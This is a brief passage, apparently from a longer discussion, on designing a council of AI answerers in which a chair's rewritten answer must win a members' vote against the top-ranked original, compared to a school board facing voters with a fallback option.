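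This suggests letting the chair choose an answer but not rewrite it. The user would then lose any useful details from the other answers, and combining those details is the main reason to write a new text for a long research question. A council could instead let its members vote between the chair's draft and the top-ranked original. The chair would then be like a school board whose voters have a good fallback, because its draft would pass only if most members thought it improved on that original.
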